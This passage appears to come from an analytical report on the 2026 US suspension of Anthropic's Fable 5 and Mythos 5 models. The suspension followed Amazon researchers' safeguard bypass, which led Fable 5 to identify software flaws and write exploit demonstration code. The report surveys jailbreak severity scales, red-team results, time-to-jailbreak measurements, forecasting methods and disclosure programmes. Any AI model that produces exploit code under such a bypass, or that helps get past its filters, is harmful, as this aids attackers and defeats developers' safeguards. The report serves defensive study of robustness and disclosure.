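In *The week that changed AI*, Herrera and Nolan (2026) trace the order to Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Amazon's researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic, and Amazon's chief executive then mentioned the finding to US officials. On 12 June, the government demanded that Anthropic fix the problem or withdraw the models. It then barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening.

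Officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous hacking abilities. Politico reported that they felt they had "proof" that Amazon's findings raised national security concerns, according to a summary by IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. They also told Politico that export controls were a last resort after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate (Fortune, 2026).

The jailbreak was probably not officials' only concern. In the letter ordering the suspension, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere could deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Officials also suspected that a China-linked group had already used Mythos, Albergotti reported in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*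 (2026). Even a perfect estimate of jailbreak susceptibility would not have resolved that suspicion.

Anthropic considered the bypass minor. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models could find the same flaws, and lists eight that could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model.

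Some outside specialists agreed. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who had advised on an international export-control agreement, reviewed the research and concluded that it showed ordinary defensive work and no bypass. Dozens of specialists signed an open letter making a similar case, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. Moussouris got her copy of the research from Anthropic, which had an interest in the outcome. But the comparison with other models is strong evidence, because anyone with the research could repeat it. The government's case is harder to assess because its letter, according to Anthropic, gave no specific details of the security concern.

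Anthropic called the finding a minor jailbreak, so it disagreed with Moussouris about whether the safeguards had failed. An attack success rate (ASR) would not have settled the disagreement, because calculating one requires first deciding whether the answers count as harmful.

### What the officials asked for

Officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, according to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan. Many AI security experts replied that every current model can be jailbroken in some way and that no technical fix is known. The officials were in effect demanding perfect worst-case robustness. Red-teaming can only show that a system falls short of this standard, and existing robustness certificates cover changes to only a few tokens.

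A workable standard has to distinguish between kinds of jailbreak. Anthropic deliberately sets Fable 5's filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, and these fall in what it calls the safety margin. A minor jailbreak gets past the filters but unlocks only behaviour inside this margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, while a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. The difference between narrow and universal jailbreaks matters most for an attack with several stages, because someone with a narrow jailbreak may get help with one stage and be refused at the next.

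After the suspension, Anthropic published a draft scale for grading jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It has five levels, from 0 to 4, and four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- how many different tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily attackers could obtain it

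A jailbreak that scores zero on the first criterion is graded level 0 without further scoring. Amazon's finding would score at or near the bottom on that criterion if Anthropic's account of it is right.

Nobody could calculate a jailbreak's severity from a model's internals, because the same model behavior can be more or less severe depending on what other tools can do. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it then, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been severe. If a jailbroken model finds it today, the severity level is zero because every scanner already detects it.

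### How access returned

On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a limited group. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that this group consisted of more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the export controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

Lutnick set out the terms in a letter seen by Reuters. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters. None of the reported terms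 required safeguards to be impossible to bypass.

Anthropic also promised to give government testers early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, notify officials of significant jailbreaks, and provide computing power for government research.

### A failure that someone can fix

Amazon's report gave Anthropic an example of what to block, which no susceptibility score could have provided. Within about two weeks, the company had trained a new filter that stopped the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

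The fix has limits. The 99% figure applies to only one technique, and because an attacker can keep retrying, even a 1% failure rate would let some attempts through. Anthropic says the answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker would need. The new filter also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Still, one example can help against related attacks. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) points to methods that can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples.

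Large automated tests can also show which kinds of attack still work. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) describes hundreds of thousands of attempts to get the two models to fulfil 7,826 harmful requests, with three judge models rechecking every apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks. Fixed ways of disguising a request almost never worked, and most successes came from attacks that adapted over repeated attempts. A developer could use this to decide what to train against next.

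### Effort measured in hours

Red-teaming also shows how long a jailbreak takes to find. By December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had broken every model it had tested, but the time needed rose from 10 minutes for one model to over seven hours for another. The UK government described this as a roughly 40-fold improvement.

According to Davies, the testers broke the first model with a public attack they already knew about, so part of the increase may reflect the difference between reusing an attack and finding a new one. Davies called time a rough measure. He also found that breaking different companies' latest models took anywhere from about 30 minutes to about five hours, and said that his team's attacks had grown more sophisticated whenever defences improved.

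The institute does not appear to have published a comparable time for a 2026 model, and other results from that year are mixed. In February, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. But Fable 5 withstood the 1,000-hour bounty, and Anthropic said on 30 June that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for it. By August, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, someone had found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that FAR.AI's testers did not break for their leaderboard.

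A thousand hours of testing without finding a universal jailbreak is encouraging, but it leaves a substantial chance that attackers will find one after release. Suppose that finding one takes 1,000 hours on average, with an equal chance of success each hour. Testers would then have a 37% chance of finding nothing in 1,000 hours. If people spent another 5,000 hours trying after release, the chance that they all failed would be under 1%. Treating all hours as equal is a simplification, since an expert may achieve more in one hour than a beginner does in a hundred. But public attackers can easily put in more hours than testers, and Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

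### Which estimates could have helped

Measures based on the model alone would have been little help in assessing Fable 5. Since it shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, the geometry of the refusal direction, an N-GLARE score or an analysis of the training data should come out the same for both, at least under the same system prompt. Yet Anthropic considered only one of them safe to release to the public. The new filter would not have changed these measures either, because it left the model unchanged. Anthropic has kept changing the filters since then, for example by rewriting the rules for Fable 5's biology filter.

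Filters are models too, so researchers could apply some of the same methods to them. They could train a probe on a filter's activations to predict which attacks would get past it, or compute a certificate for it. The probe would need examples of successful attacks, which were scarce for Fable 5.

Helm and colleagues' method needs only a system's answers, so it would take the filters into account. But when Fable 5's filters flag a request, Opus 4.8 answers it, so a map based on sensitive requests would partly show the position of Opus 4.8. The method also predicts an average over a fixed set of attacks, and Fable 5 resisted fixed disguises better than other attacks.

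Tail forecasts like those by Jones and colleagues could probably have helped most. Anthropic could have measured how often each attack prompt got past the complete system, then forecast how the chance of at least one failure would grow with use. A forecast that some narrow bypass was very likely within days would have given officials less reason to treat Amazon's finding as a surprise. But testers would have needed attacks that sometimes worked, and the forecast would not have covered techniques missing from their collection. A trend based on the model's capability would have been even less specific.

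The main disagreement was about how much the bypass added to what attackers could already do, which none of these estimates measures. The most useful evidence came from giving other models the same task.

### Who could look inside the model

Fable 5's weights are not public, so nobody could have measured its activations without Anthropic's help. The June commitments give government partners early access for testing capabilities and safeguards, but do not mention weights or activations.

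Independent researchers have even less access and may struggle to report what they find. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, only OpenAI and Anthropic offer any concrete way to report jailbreaks. When Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI (now SpaceXAI) in October 2025, the only response was an automated reply. OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks require non-disclosure agreements that can keep findings secret indefinitely. This secrecy makes it harder to check predictors, because researchers need to know which attacks worked. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open, since anyone can submit a finding without such an agreement and publish it after coordinating the timing with the company.
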